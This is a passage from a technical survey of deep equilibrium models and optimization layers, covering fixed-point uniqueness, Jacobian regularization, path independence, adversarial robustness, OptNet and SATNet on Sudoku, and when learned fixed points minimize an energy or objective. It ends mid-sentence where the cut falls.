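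The condition also excludes some maps that, when repeated, bring every starting state to the same fixed point. For example, the map from (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) fails because of the large weight of 10, which moves some states away from the fixed point before they approach it. Revay and colleagues relaxed the condition by allowing each component of the state to have its own scale. The map passes if b is given enough more weight than a when measuring distance. Designers can therefore use a wider range of weights with the same guarantee.

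### Positive concave maps

In *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models*, Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante (2024) obtained a unique fixed point by keeping the states and the weights on them nonnegative and using a σ that rises but flattens out, such as tanh for positive numbers. The map must also give a positive output at zero.

The map tanh(2z + 0.1) shows why this works. At z = 0 its output is about 0.1, which is above z. The curve gets steadily flatter as z increases, so above zero it crosses the line output = input exactly once, near z = 0.97. Plain iteration reaches that point from any start at or above zero. The map has two more fixed points below zero, but the model's states are never negative. Without the 0.1, zero would also be a fixed point, so the model would have two.

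This map isn't a contraction, because its slope near zero is almost 2. Gabor and colleagues trained networks with four activation functions. With three of them, the largest stretching factor of the weight matrix also exceeded 1 for most of training, so the usual contraction test would not have shown that the fixed point was unique.

The drawback is that increasing one component of the state can never lower another, so increasing any part of the equilibrium layer's input can never lower any part of the fixed point. Layers before and after the equilibrium layer can have negative weights, so the whole network isn't limited in this way, but that layer can't represent one feature suppressing another.

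These restrictions did little harm on small image tasks. With a single convolutional equilibrium layer, the best positive concave model reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.0% for the monotone network. A larger model with data augmentation reached 89.2% with 661,000 parameters, but it used three equilibrium layers with ordinary downsampling between them, so the comparison with the larger monotone network is less direct. With a sigmoid activation, plain iteration converged in fewer than eight passes, and the number of passes did not grow during training. Gabor and colleagues tested only image classification, so it is still unknown whether a language model could work under the same restrictions.

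### Jacobian regularization

Bai and colleagues took a less restrictive approach in 2021. They left the update map unconstrained and added a penalty on the size of its Jacobian J at the fixed point:

total loss = original loss + γ|εᵀJ|²/d

Here ε is a vector of random numbers, d is the number of components in the state, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, |εᵀJ|² equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of J, and the square root of that sum is at least as large as the spectral radius of J. One random vector per training step is enough, so the penalty takes about as much computation as one more step of the backward solve. It also increases training memory by roughly 30%.

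| Task | Solver steps without penalty | With penalty | Score without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 30 | 12 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 17 | 6 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet, small model (accuracy) | 27 | 14 | 75.4% | 74.5% |

Stopping an unpenalized model early isn't an adequate substitute for the penalty. After 12 steps its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 29.2, and after 6 steps its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.1%. The penalty also stopped a transformer block with a different placement of normalization from diverging. With the penalty, training the language model took 1.5 times as long as training an 18-layer transformer, compared with 3.1 times without it. The drop in accuracy may depend on the training setup, since Sato and Iiduka's version of the same method lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10.

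The penalty does not guarantee existence, uniqueness or convergence. For a linear map with slope w, it adds a term proportional to w² to the loss, but training can still lead to w = 1.2 if that lowers the original loss by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty is also applied only at the states where the solver stopped on training inputs. For example, tanh(2z) has two stable fixed points and a small slope at both, so a small Jacobian at those states does not imply a unique fixed point. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their method alleviates the growing instability but does not fundamentally solve it.

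### Path independence

A model's long-run behaviour may be independent of its starting state even when its architecture doesn't guarantee this. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a model path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. That behaviour is usually a fixed point, but it can be a repeating cycle.

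To measure this, they ran the solver on each input from the usual starting state, then again from the final state for a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the example tanh(2z + x), the solver starts at 0 and reaches about 0.97 for the input 0.1 and −0.97 for −0.1. When each run starts from the other input's final state, it stays on that side of zero, so the two results for each input have opposite signs and the score is −1. With inputs of 0.6 and −0.6, each map has only one fixed point, so the score is 1.

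As a harder test, Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would make a trained network give wrong answers. On mazes larger than those in training, the search reduced the accuracy of a network with a score of 0.32 from 87% to 0%. A network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100%, and the search found no start that changed its answer. The search could have missed a bad start, so this is strong evidence of path independence but not a proof.

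Among networks trained with different settings, those with higher path-independence scores tended to be more accurate when they ran for many more passes than in training, including on harder problems. To test whether path independence was a cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on a task that involves running totals of bits. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both the score and the accuracy, while penalizing agreement between different starts lowered both. Each change could also have affected the networks in other ways, but a causal link is more likely because accuracy rose and fell with the score.

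On the same task, individual answers that didn't depend on the starting state were much more likely to be correct, so users can check answers with the score, without labelled data. A network can be accurate without fully converging. In one maze network, plain iteration and Broyden's method ended in different cycles, but both gave accuracies above 99.9%.

### Disturbed states and changed inputs

If a fixed point attracts nearby states, a small disturbance to the state dies away as long as the input stays the same. But changing the input changes the update map, which moves the fixed point. The map 0.5z + 100x is a contraction in z, so iterating it shrinks any disturbance to z toward zero. Its fixed point is 200x, however, so a change of 0.01 in the input moves the output by 2.

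Suppose the map shrinks distances between states by a factor of c, and a unit change in the input changes the result of one pass by at most k. Then the fixed point moves by at most k/(1 − c) per unit of input. Contraction limits c but not k. For monotone networks, Kolter gives the corresponding bound as the size of U divided by m, and the condition for uniqueness doesn't limit U. Revay and colleagues therefore use one condition for uniqueness and a stricter one, involving the input and output weights as well as W, to keep sensitivity within a chosen limit. In small image experiments, networks that met the stricter condition were more robust to attack and lost little accuracy.

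An adversarial attack tests input robustness by making small changes to an image, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, note that researchers had expected DEQs to resist such changes because their fixed points attract nearby states. When they trained a DEQ with Bai and colleagues' 2021 recipe, a standard ten-step attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 0%. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) had already introduced a faster attack on DEQs, which solves for the harmful input and the fixed point at the same time.

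Yang and colleagues attacked a model with no guarantee of a unique fixed point, so their result doesn't directly show how robust a monotone network would be. But uniqueness alone doesn't establish that a monotone network is robust. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) treats robustness as a property that must be certified separately.

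The usual defence is adversarial training, or training on attacked images. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that researchers often combine it with DEQs because DEQs alone are not robust. Yang and colleagues tested DEQs after such training and found no clear advantage from having a fixed point. Their smaller DEQ kept 48.4% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, compared with 48.5% for ResNet-18, an ordinary network of the same size. Under the ten-step attack, the DEQ did worse, with 47.1% against 53.6%. The method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023) later did better than ResNet-18 by also controlling the states that the solver passes through.

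A DEQ that fails to converge can look robust to adversarial attacks when it isn't. Yang and colleagues trained one on attacked images with only eight solver steps, and its fixed-point residual stayed above 75% of the size of the update map's output. The standard attack left its accuracy at about 80%, because the attack relied on implicit differentiation, which is inaccurate away from a fixed point. An attack with a different gradient estimate reduced accuracy to 37%, and one that uses no gradients reduced it to 6%.

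## Which layers solve an optimization problem that is written down?

An optimization layer solves a problem that its designer writes down as an objective and usually some constraints, whereas the designer of a DEQ doesn't have to state a quantity for the fixed point to minimize. The optimization layer therefore optimizes by construction, but knowing this may tell us little about what the network has learned or how it computes its answer.

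### OptNet

The quadratic program in each of Amos and Kolter's OptNet layers has the form

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Training can set any of the coefficients Q, q, A, b, G and h that the preceding layer doesn't supply, just as it sets ordinary weights.

For example, suppose a layer takes a number x and returns the number z that minimizes ½z² − xz subject to z ≤ h. Without the constraint, the minimum is at z = x, so the layer returns x when x is below h, and h otherwise. With x = 3 and h = 2, it returns 2.

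To train such a layer, Amos and Kolter differentiate the optimality conditions, the equations that every solution satisfies. In the example these are

z − x + λ = 0 and λ(z − h) = 0

where λ, which is never negative, measures how hard the constraint pushes against the objective. At x = 3 and h = 2, the solution has z = 2 and λ = 1. Implicit differentiation works here as it does for a DEQ. It shows that z moves one for one with h while the constraint is active, and doesn't respond to x. If the correct output were 2.5, training would therefore raise h. In this way a layer can learn a limit that nobody told it.

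The solver corrects a candidate solution step by step until it satisfies the optimality conditions, and the backward pass can reuse most of the computation from the solver's last step. The amount of computation the solver needs grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, so Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at under 1,000 dimensions.

One experiment with OptNet layers compared hand-written objectives with learned ones. The task was to remove noise from signals made of flat stretches and sudden jumps. A standard method, which picks a signal that is close to the noisy one but changes little between neighbouring points, had a test error of 16.5. An OptNet layer that learned which changes to penalize from a random start had an error of 53.3, worse than the 29.8 of an ordinary network. When training started from the standard objective and adjusted it, the error fell to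 14.4.

### Learning the rules of Sudoku

Amos and Kolter's main demonstration used 4 × 4 Sudoku, where every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The state z had 64 components, one for each digit in each cell. They set the objective by fixing Q and taking q directly from the digits already on the board, and they required z to be nonnegative. The layer had to learn which grids were allowed by fitting A and b to 9,000 solved puzzles, without being given the rules. It learned most of the constraints in its first three passes through the data. A ten-layer convolutional network overfitted the training puzzles and did much worse on 1,000 new ones.

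Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, based a layer on a different problem, called MAXSAT. It asks for true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, such as "the first cell is not 3, or the second cell is not 3". To make the problem differentiable, they replaced each true-or-false variable with a vector vᵢ of length 1. Its angle to a reference vector gives the probability that the variable is true. The layer then solves

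minimize Σⱼ |Σᵢ sᵢⱼvᵢ|², subject to |vᵢ| = 1

where sᵢⱼ is the weight of variable i in clause j. The solver updates one vector at a time, choosing the direction that minimizes the objective while the others stay still. It stops when the updates no longer change anything, so the solution is also a fixed point of the solver's update.

The table gives the share of new puzzles that each network solved completely in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

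| Network | 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 | 9 × 9 with scrambled encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 93% | 0.04% | 0% |
| The same, told which cells are blank | 99% | 15.1% | 0% |
| OptNet | 100% | Little progress after days of training | Not tested |
| SATNet | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Scrambling the encoding removes the visual layout of the board but preserves the logical relations, so SATNet's unchanged score is good evidence that it learned those relations. SATNet also comes closer than the Sudoku version of OptNet to having a learned objective. People chose the general form of the objective, which penalizes violated clauses, but training set every weight sᵢⱼ.

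When the puzzles were images of digits, a convolutional network read the cells and passed its guesses to SATNet. Together they solved 63.2% of the puzzles, while a perfect solver would have solved about 74.7% given the expected errors in reading digits. *What must be built in?* (2026) reports that later work questioned whether SATNet can learn the rules from raw images. One such critique is *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023).

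OptNet's trouble with 9 × 9 boards may depend on the set-up. In *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2026), OptNet's error fell about as quickly as that of newer methods on boards up to 16 × 16, although on the largest boards each OptNet epoch took three times as long as the fastest method's. In that experiment, a model predicted scores for the digits and the layer enforced the Sudoku constraints, which may be easier than discovering the constraints. The Tiny Recursive Model solved most of a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles without a written optimization problem.

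### Two levels of objective

OptNet requires designers to express their problem as a quadratic program. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed much of this work. A designer writes a convex problem (one in which every local minimum is a global minimum) in a few lines of code, and the paper's software converts it to a standard form, solves it and computes the gradients. In one example, a controller chose each action by minimizing a small cost function, and training that function's coefficients cut the controller's average running cost by roughly 40%.

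This example has two objectives. Crockett and Fessler (2022), in *Bilevel Methods for Image Reconstruction*, call them the lower-level cost, which the layer minimizes for each input, and the upper-level loss, which training minimizes. In medical imaging, the lower-level cost might favour an image that fits the scanner's measurements and looks smooth after passing through certain filters. People choose the form of this cost, and training sets the filters and their weights by comparing the reconstructed images with known good ones.

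The two objectives have to differ because a scanner in use has no known good image to compare against. But people wrote both objectives, so they can inspect the difference. That would be much harder with a mesa-objective, which is the objective of an optimizer that training has produced.

Newer software such as *lapanda* (2026) extends these layers to constrained nonconvex problems. A solver for such a problem may stop at a local minimum, so the layer may not return the best state even though its objective is written down.

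### A controller and a network at one fixed point

Model predictive control steers a robot by repeated planning. At each time step, the controller solves an optimization problem to plan the next few moves, carries out the first, and plans again. In the usual combination with a neural network, the network predicts a set of waypoints once, and the solver finds a feasible path that stays close to them. Gurumurthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DEQ-MPC*, instead let the network see the solver's unfinished path and revise the waypoints. Their system alternates between two steps:

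θᵢ = network(x, τᵢ₋₁)

τᵢ = solver(θᵢ, τᵢ₋₁)

Here θ is the set of waypoints, τ is the planned path, and x is the robot's current observation. At a joint fixed point, the network would predict the same waypoints again and the solver would keep the same path. In a simulated drone task with obstacles, the fixed-point residual fell below 0.001 within six rounds. The network can be an ordinary feedforward network or a DEQ, which has its own fixed point within each round.

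The designers wrote down the robot's physics, limits such as the minimum distance from obstacles, and a cost that penalizes control effort and distance from the waypoints. The network learned where to put the waypoints by imitating expert trajectories.

Gurumurthy and colleagues write the whole system as a single minimization over the path and waypoints, but alternating between the network and the solver doesn't necessarily find that minimum. The solver treats the waypoints as fixed, even though a different path would change them. Suppose the path τ and the waypoints θ are single numbers, the cost is (τ − θ)² + τ², and the network predicts θ = 0.5τ + 1. The alternation settles at τ = 0.67 and θ = 1.33, where the path is optimal for its waypoints and the cost is 0.89. At τ = 0.4, the network would predict θ = 1.2 and the cost would be 0.8.

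In six simulated tasks, from swinging up a pendulum to flying a drone among moving obstacles, the alternating systems mostly outperformed those that predicted waypoints once. Their lead grew as the obstacles became larger. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint fixed point, because the researchers trained the alternating systems on both intermediate and final paths, and the others only on final ones. In most tasks the trained controllers ran one round per time step, starting from the previous plan, so they didn't solve for a new fixed point each time.

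The researchers also flew a small real drone among 40 virtual obstacles, three times with each controller. The alternating system with a DEQ completed all three flights, and each of the other three controllers failed once. A difference of one flight is too small to show which controller is more reliable.

### Finding the equilibrium and the best input together

In DEQ-MPC, an optimization solver is part of the model. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* starts from an ordinary DEQ and searches for the input x whose fixed point minimizes a chosen loss ℓ. For example, if the DEQ generates images from short codes, the task may be to find the code that best reproduces a given photograph.

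The obvious method finds the fixed point, solves the backward equation for the gradient, moves x a little, and starts again. The joint method makes one step of progress on all three at once:

z ← f(z; x)

μ ← Jᵀμ + ∂ℓ/∂z

x ← x − α(∂f/∂x)ᵀμ

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to z, μ is the vector v from the backward equation, and α is the step size. If nothing changes any more, then z is a fixed point for the input x, and the gradient of the loss with respect to x is zero. These are also the optimality conditions for minimizing ℓ subject to the constraint z = f(z; x). They don't guarantee the best input, since the gradient is also zero at a merely local minimum.

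For the map 0.5z + x and the loss ½(z − 3)², the best input is 1.5, which gives z = 3. The joint iteration converges to these values with a step size of 0.02, but with a step size of 0.4, x swings ever more widely around 1.5. The slower method would still converge with the larger step size. The joint iteration can therefore diverge even when the map is a contraction in z.

In the image experiment, 40 joint iterations took 0.86 seconds, while 40 steps of a standard optimizer that solved for the fixed point each time took 7.7 seconds. On photographs of faces, a model trained with the joint method produced more realistic reconstructions than the standard generators in the comparison. But the loss fluctuated more as it decreased, and the joint problem often took 50 to 100 iterations to converge, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary DEQ.

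The researchers wrote the loss, but the update map was learned in training. The method optimizes the loss over x, and the DEQ's fixed-point equation serves only as a constraint. The DEQ's own fixed point for a given input therefore doesn't have to minimize any particular function.

### ReLU and softmax

Some of the most common operations in neural networks also solve optimization problems. ReLU returns the nonnegative vector nearest to its input:

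minimize ½|z − x|², subject to z ≥ 0

Amos and Kolter proved that an OptNet layer can represent a standard ReLU layer exactly. For the input (2, −1), both layers output (2, 0).

Softmax turns a list of scores x into positive numbers that sum to one, with the i-th number proportional to the exponential of xᵢ. *The Limited Multi-Label Projection Layer* (2019) gives the corresponding problem:

maximize xᵀz + H(z), subject to z₁ + z₂ + … = 1

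where H(z) = −Σ zᵢ log zᵢ is the entropy, which is largest when all the numbers are equal. The first term favours high scores, and the entropy favours spreading the total out. For the scores (1, 0), softmax gives about (0.73, 0.27), where the objective is 1.31. Putting everything on the first option gives 1, and an even split gives 1.19. To derive the formula, set the derivative of the objective with respect to each zᵢ equal to the same constant. Then xᵢ − log zᵢ is the same for every i, so zᵢ is proportional to the exponential of xᵢ.

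Neither operation requires a solver. *Flexible Differentiable Optimization via Model Transformations* (2022) builds ReLU as a quadratic program to demonstrate its software, and notes that this takes more computation than the simple operation. Both objectives are hand-written and have no learned parameters, so training affects only their inputs, through the earlier layers.

Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, separate what a layer computes from how it computes it. They call a layer declarative if it is defined by an optimization problem, whatever algorithm solves it, and point out that any explicit layer can also be defined this way. A layer that computes g(x), for example, can be defined as the z that minimizes |z − g(x)|². Like the trivial fixed point of a feedforward network, this construction applies to every layer, so it can't be used to tell layers apart.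 Using the objective requires already knowing g, so it doesn't help predict the output, whereas the rules of Sudoku describe the solution to every puzzle without listing any solutions.

Even an informative objective doesn't determine how a layer computes its output. OptNet's solver keeps a candidate solution, measures how far it is from satisfying the optimality conditions, and improves it. The same solver can handle a different quadratic objective with different coefficients. ReLU compares each number with zero, without considering candidates or evaluating an objective. Yet solving ReLU's quadratic program gives the same outputs as ReLU, up to the solver's precision, so researchers have to examine a layer's computation to know whether it searches for its answer.

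## Does a learned fixed point minimize anything?

The designer of an ordinary DEQ doesn't write down an objective for its fixed points to minimize, but they may still minimize some function. For example, the fixed point of 0.5z + x minimizes ¼z² − xz. Whether a trained network has such a function depends on what "minimize" means. In two common senses, every contraction has one, so finding one shows nothing about what a particular network has learned.

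### Three senses of minimizing

Every fixed point minimizes the fixed-point residual, which is zero there and can't be negative. This holds even for a fixed point that iteration moves away from, such as −1 under the map 2z + 1. But the residual measures only whether a state has settled, and its formula is the same for every network.

Iteration doesn't always lower the residual, either. The map from (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) takes the state (20, 1), whose residual is 0.5, to (20, 0.5), whose residual is about 5. A contraction does lower the residual at every pass, because it brings any two states closer together, including a state and its successor.

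Salvatori and Forasassi built networks that minimize a version of the residual directly. Each layer in a loop holds its own state and receives a prediction of that state from the layer before it. The states follow gradient descent on an energy equal to half the sum of the squared prediction errors, which measures only how closely the states match their predictions. The energy is zero exactly when every state matches its prediction, which happens at the fixed point of the corresponding DEQ. If every map in the loop is a contraction, the descent can't settle anywhere else. Without such a condition, it can settle at a point that isn't a fixed point. For example, the map z² + z + 1 has no fixed point, but its squared residual, (z² + 1)², still has a minimum at z = 0.

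A contraction also reduces the distance to its fixed point at every iteration. But writing down that distance requires knowing the fixed point already (for the map 0.5z + 1, the distance is |z − 2|), so it can't help anyone find or explain the fixed point.

A more informative claim is that the update follows the gradient of a function E that we can write down from the weights and the input, without solving for the fixed point:

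f(z; x) = z − ∇E(z; x)

Here ∇E is the list of derivatives of E with respect to the components of the state. If each pass lowers E, E is an energy function. A fixed point of such an update is a state where ∇E is zero, which is not necessarily a minimum.

In one dimension, every continuous map has this form, because integrating z − f(z) gives E. For tanh(2z), E is ½z² − ½ log cosh(2z), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. It has minima at the two stable fixed points, near −0.96 and 0.96, and a maximum at the unstable one, 0. For −3z + 1, E is 2z² − z. The fixed point 0.25 minimizes this function, but plain iteration from 0 raises it from 0 to 1 and then to 10, because each step overshoots the minimum.

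### The symmetry test

When the state has two or more components, many maps aren't gradient steps. If f(z) = z − ∇E(z) for a smooth function E, the Jacobian of f is the identity matrix minus the matrix of second derivatives of E. That matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the Jacobian is symmetric too. This means output component a must change with input component b at the same rate as output component b changes with input component a. Conversely, if a smooth map has a symmetric Jacobian at every state, a suitable E exists.

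Take f(z) = Az + x, where z = (a, b) and x = (1, 0). The Jacobian is A. Suppose first that A has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), so each pass replaces (a, b) with (0.5b + 1, 0.5a). This matrix is symmetric, and the energy is

E(a, b) = ½a² + ½b² − ½ab − a

The derivatives of E with respect to a and b are a − ½b − 1 and b − ½a. Subtracting them from a and b gives the update. Both derivatives are zero at (4/3, 2/3), where E has its minimum of −2/3.

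Changing one sign gives A the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Each pass then replaces (a, b) with (1 − 0.5b, 0.5a). The iteration still converges, but to (0.8, 0.4). Each pass halves the distance to that point and rotates the state around it by a quarter turn, so the states spiral inwards.

| Passes | Symmetric map: state | E | Rotating map: state | Distance to (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.894 |
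| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | −0.625 | (1, 0.5) | 0.224 |
| 3 | (1.25, 0.5) | −0.656 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.112 |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.625) | −0.664 | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.056 |

The rotating map isn't a gradient step on any function. Such a function would need partial derivatives a + ½b − 1 with respect to a and b − ½a with respect to b. Its two mixed second derivatives would have to be equal, but differentiating the first expression with respect to b gives ½, and differentiating the second with respect to a gives −½.

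Another function can still fall along the path. The squared fixed-point residual of the rotating map is

1.25a² + 1.25b² − 2a − b + 1

We can write this quantity down without knowing the fixed point, and each pass divides it by four, so it counts as an energy function. The update doesn't follow its gradient, since every step points about 27 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. An update that fails the symmetry test therefore can't be gradient descent, but it may still lower some function at every pass.

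The point (0.8, 0.4) is also the equilibrium of a two-player game. One player chooses a to minimize ½a² + ½ab − a, and the other chooses b to minimize ½b² − ½ab. The point is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can lower their own objective by changing only their own number. The shared term ½ab has opposite signs in the two objectives, so any change in it that helps one player hurts the other. *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2020) lists Nash equilibria among the problems that go beyond minimization but that fixed-point methods can handle.

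The result of the symmetry test depends on the units of the state. If we double the scale of b in the symmetric example, the update becomes (0.25b + 1, a), and its Jacobian is no longer symmetric. The process is the same, but in the new units it is gradient descent with a step size four times as large for b as for a. Rescaling cannot make the rotating map symmetric, because its two influences have opposite signs and rescaling does not change that.

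Researchers can apply the test to a large network without computing its whole Jacobian J. They can compare uᵀJv with vᵀJu for two random vectors u and v, and any difference shows that J isn't symmetric. For a state with 75,000 components, symmetry requires about 2.8 billion pairs of entries to match. Ordinary DEQ training doesn't push J toward symmetry, so a trained DEQ probably fails the test unless its architecture forces J to be symmetric.

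### Hopfield networks

The best-known networks with an energy function are the associative memories that John Hopfield described in 1982. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* traces their design to the Ising model, a model of magnetism in physics. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and the weight wᵢⱼ gives the strength of the connection between units i and j. The energy, as *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* gives it, is

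E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. Units update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its weighted input, Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. If the weights are symmetric and no unit connects to itself, the part of the energy that involves unit i is −xᵢ times this input. Matching the sign of the input therefore never raises the energy. A network with finitely many states can't keep lowering its energy forever, so it settles. Training places the patterns to be remembered at low points of the energy, and a damaged pattern moves downhill towards one of them.

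With two units and both weights equal to 1, the energy is −x₁x₂. It is −1 when the units agree and 1 when they disagree, and a single update makes them agree. If instead w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1. Starting from (1, 1) and updating unit 2 first, the network goes to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1), and repeats this cycle forever. The two terms in the energy cancel, so the energy is zero in every state.

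*Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that replacing an asymmetric weight matrix with its symmetric part leaves the value of the energy unchanged. But the replacement can change the dynamics completely. In the two-unit example, the symmetric part is zero, so the network that cycles has the same energy as a network with no connections.

A similar result holds for the standard one-layer update σ(Wz + Ux + b). Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, showed that a wide range of activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, are proximal operators. The proximal operator of a function φ takes an input v and returns the z that minimizes

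φ(z) + ½|z − v|²

It finds a compromise between lowering φ and staying close to v. For ReLU, φ is zero when every component of z is nonnegative and infinite otherwise. Where φ is smooth, the best z satisfies ∇φ(z) + z − v = 0. At a fixed point of the layer, v = Wz + Ux + b, so

∇φ(z) + z − Wz − Ux − b = 0

If W is symmetric, the left-hand side is the gradient of

φ(z) + ½|z|² − ½zᵀWz − zᵀ(Ux + b)

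and every fixed point is a stationary point of this function. If W isn't symmetric, the term Wz isn't the gradient of any function. Combettes and Pesquet proved, under suitable conditions, that repeating a group of layers leads to a state that satisfies a balance condition of this kind, called a variational inequality. In general it doesn't come from a minimization problem.

Monotone operator networks show that a unique fixed point doesn't require an objective. Winston and Kolter's formula for W includes an antisymmetric part, B − Bᵀ. When B = 0, the function above is strictly convex, and the unique fixed point is its minimum. Training can produce a nonzero B, and then the fixed point is still unique but doesn't have to minimize this function.

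### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which Salvatori and Forasassi used for training, needs an energy E to compute a gradient from the difference between the network's resting states with and without a nudge. The nudge adds βC to E, where C is the loss on the output and β is a small number. The difference between the derivatives of E with respect to each weight at the two resting states, divided by β, approaches the gradient of the loss as β approaches zero. Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems*, note that the method doesn't require the resting state to be a minimum of the energy.

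The method requires symmetric influences. To train the weights that feed b, we need to know how a change in b affects the cost. If the cost is simply a, nudging a downwards and watching b measures how a affects b instead. These two effects are equal in the symmetric two-dimensional example but have opposite signs in the rotating one. There, lowering a makes b fall, which suggests that lowering b would reduce the cost. But raising b by a small amount ε moves the resting value of a from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.4ε, so training should raise b.

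An earlier extension of the method did not account for this problem. Scurria and colleagues show that the error in its gradient estimate grows with the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian relative to the symmetric part. If the Jacobian were purely antisymmetric, the estimate would be the exact negative of the true gradient. The earlier method could also train only the last layer of a feedforward network, because a nudge to the output can't travel back to earlier layers.

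Scurria and colleagues correct the estimate by measuring the antisymmetric part at the first resting state and adding a term to the nudged dynamics that reverses it. They also derived a version of this correction from an energy. Let F(z) be the rate at which the state changes, which is zero at rest. They keep two copies of the state, z and z′, and define

H(z, z′) = −(z − z′)ᵀF((z + z′)/2)

Doubling the state gives any smooth system, including the rotating map, an energy H that is useful for training. However, the resting state is a saddle point of H, which z minimizes and z′ maximizes, so doubling doesn't turn the original fixed point into a minimum.

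### Layers with a built-in objective

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, asked which learned layers have an underlying optimization problem. They changed the usual layer so that the same weight matrix appears twice:

f(z) = (1/μ) Wᵀσ(Wz + Ux + b)

The Jacobian of this map is WᵀDW/μ, where D is a diagonal matrix that contains the slopes of σ. It is symmetric whatever weights training chooses. If σ never decreases, and μ is at least the largest slope of σ times the square of the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, all the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The fixed points then minimize the convex function

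½|z|² − ψ(z)

where ψ is a function whose gradient is f. To build it, apply the integral of σ to each component of Wz + Ux + b, add the results and divide by μ. Xie and colleagues state their theorem for a closely related function φ with the same minimizers, chosen so that f is exactly its proximal operator.

For example, the layer ½σ(½z + 3), with ReLU as σ, has its fixed point at z = 2. When ½z + 3 is positive, the convex function is ½z² − ½(½z + 3)². Its minimum is −6, at z = 2, and it equals −4.5 at both z = 0 and z = 4.

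This is a learned objective in a stronger sense than the fixed-point residual is. It depends on the trained weights, and we can write it down without knowing the fixed point. But the network can reach the objective's minimum without representing or evaluating the objective, which matters for whether it could count as a mesa-objective.

Xie and colleagues also proved that any feedforward network can be rewritten as a chain of layers of this form, without the scaling, if the hidden states are wide enough. This doesn't give the whole network an objective, because the Jacobian of two layers in sequence is the product of their Jacobians, and the product of two symmetric matrices usually isn't symmetric.

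Two layers in a loop do have a joint objective, if we keep track of both states. Suppose layer 1 is the proximal operator of φ₁ and layer 2 that of φ₂. At a fixed point of the loop, the two states minimize

φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + ½|z₁ − z₂|²

Each layer minimizes this function over its own state while the other state stays the same, so no pass can raise it.

This argument fails with three layers. Layer 1 brings z₁ closer to z₃, layer 2 brings z₂ closer to z₁, and layer 3 brings z₃ closer to z₂. Each state depends on the one before it but doesn't directly affect that earlier state. With two layers, the state before and the state after are the same, so the two states affect each other directly.

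A loop of three simple layers shows the effect:

z₁ = ½z₃, z₂ = ½z₁, z₃ = ½z₂ + 3.5

Each layer has the form that Xie and colleagues require, with σ(v) = v. The layers' objectives are ½z₁², ½z₂² and ½(z₃ − 7)², and the loop settles at (2, 1, 4). Layers 1 and 2 have identical objectives but end in different states because layer 1 comes directly after layer 3. Running layer 2 before layer 1 would swap the two values. The sum of the three objectives and an equally weighted penalty on the distance between each pair of states is symmetric in z₁ and z₂. These two states are equal at the sum's minimum, so the loop's fixed point is not that minimum.

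For any number of layers, Xie and colleagues obtained the balance condition

0 ∈ ∂Φ(z) + (I − P)z

Here z contains all the layers' states, and Φ is the sum of their objectives. The symbol ∂Φ is the generalized gradient, which also covers functions with corners, and P replaces each state with the one before it. The matrix I − P is symmetric for two layers but not for three or more. They wrote that one could still "loosely treat" the equilibrium as a minimizer, because the extra term is a weak constraint that reduces the differences between the states.

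The three-layer example suggests that this is too generous. Minimizing Φ alone gives (0, 0, 7). Keeping only the symmetric part of I − P, which comes from a penalty on differences, gives (1.4, 1.4, 4.2). Adding the antisymmetric part moves the answer to (2, 1, 4). That shift isn't small, and no penalty that weights every pair of states equally can produce it.

Xie and colleagues recovered an objective for longer loops in a limiting case, where each layer moves the state only a small fraction α of the way to its usual output. As α approaches zero, all the states approach a common value y. If at least one layer is a strict contraction, y is part of the solution to

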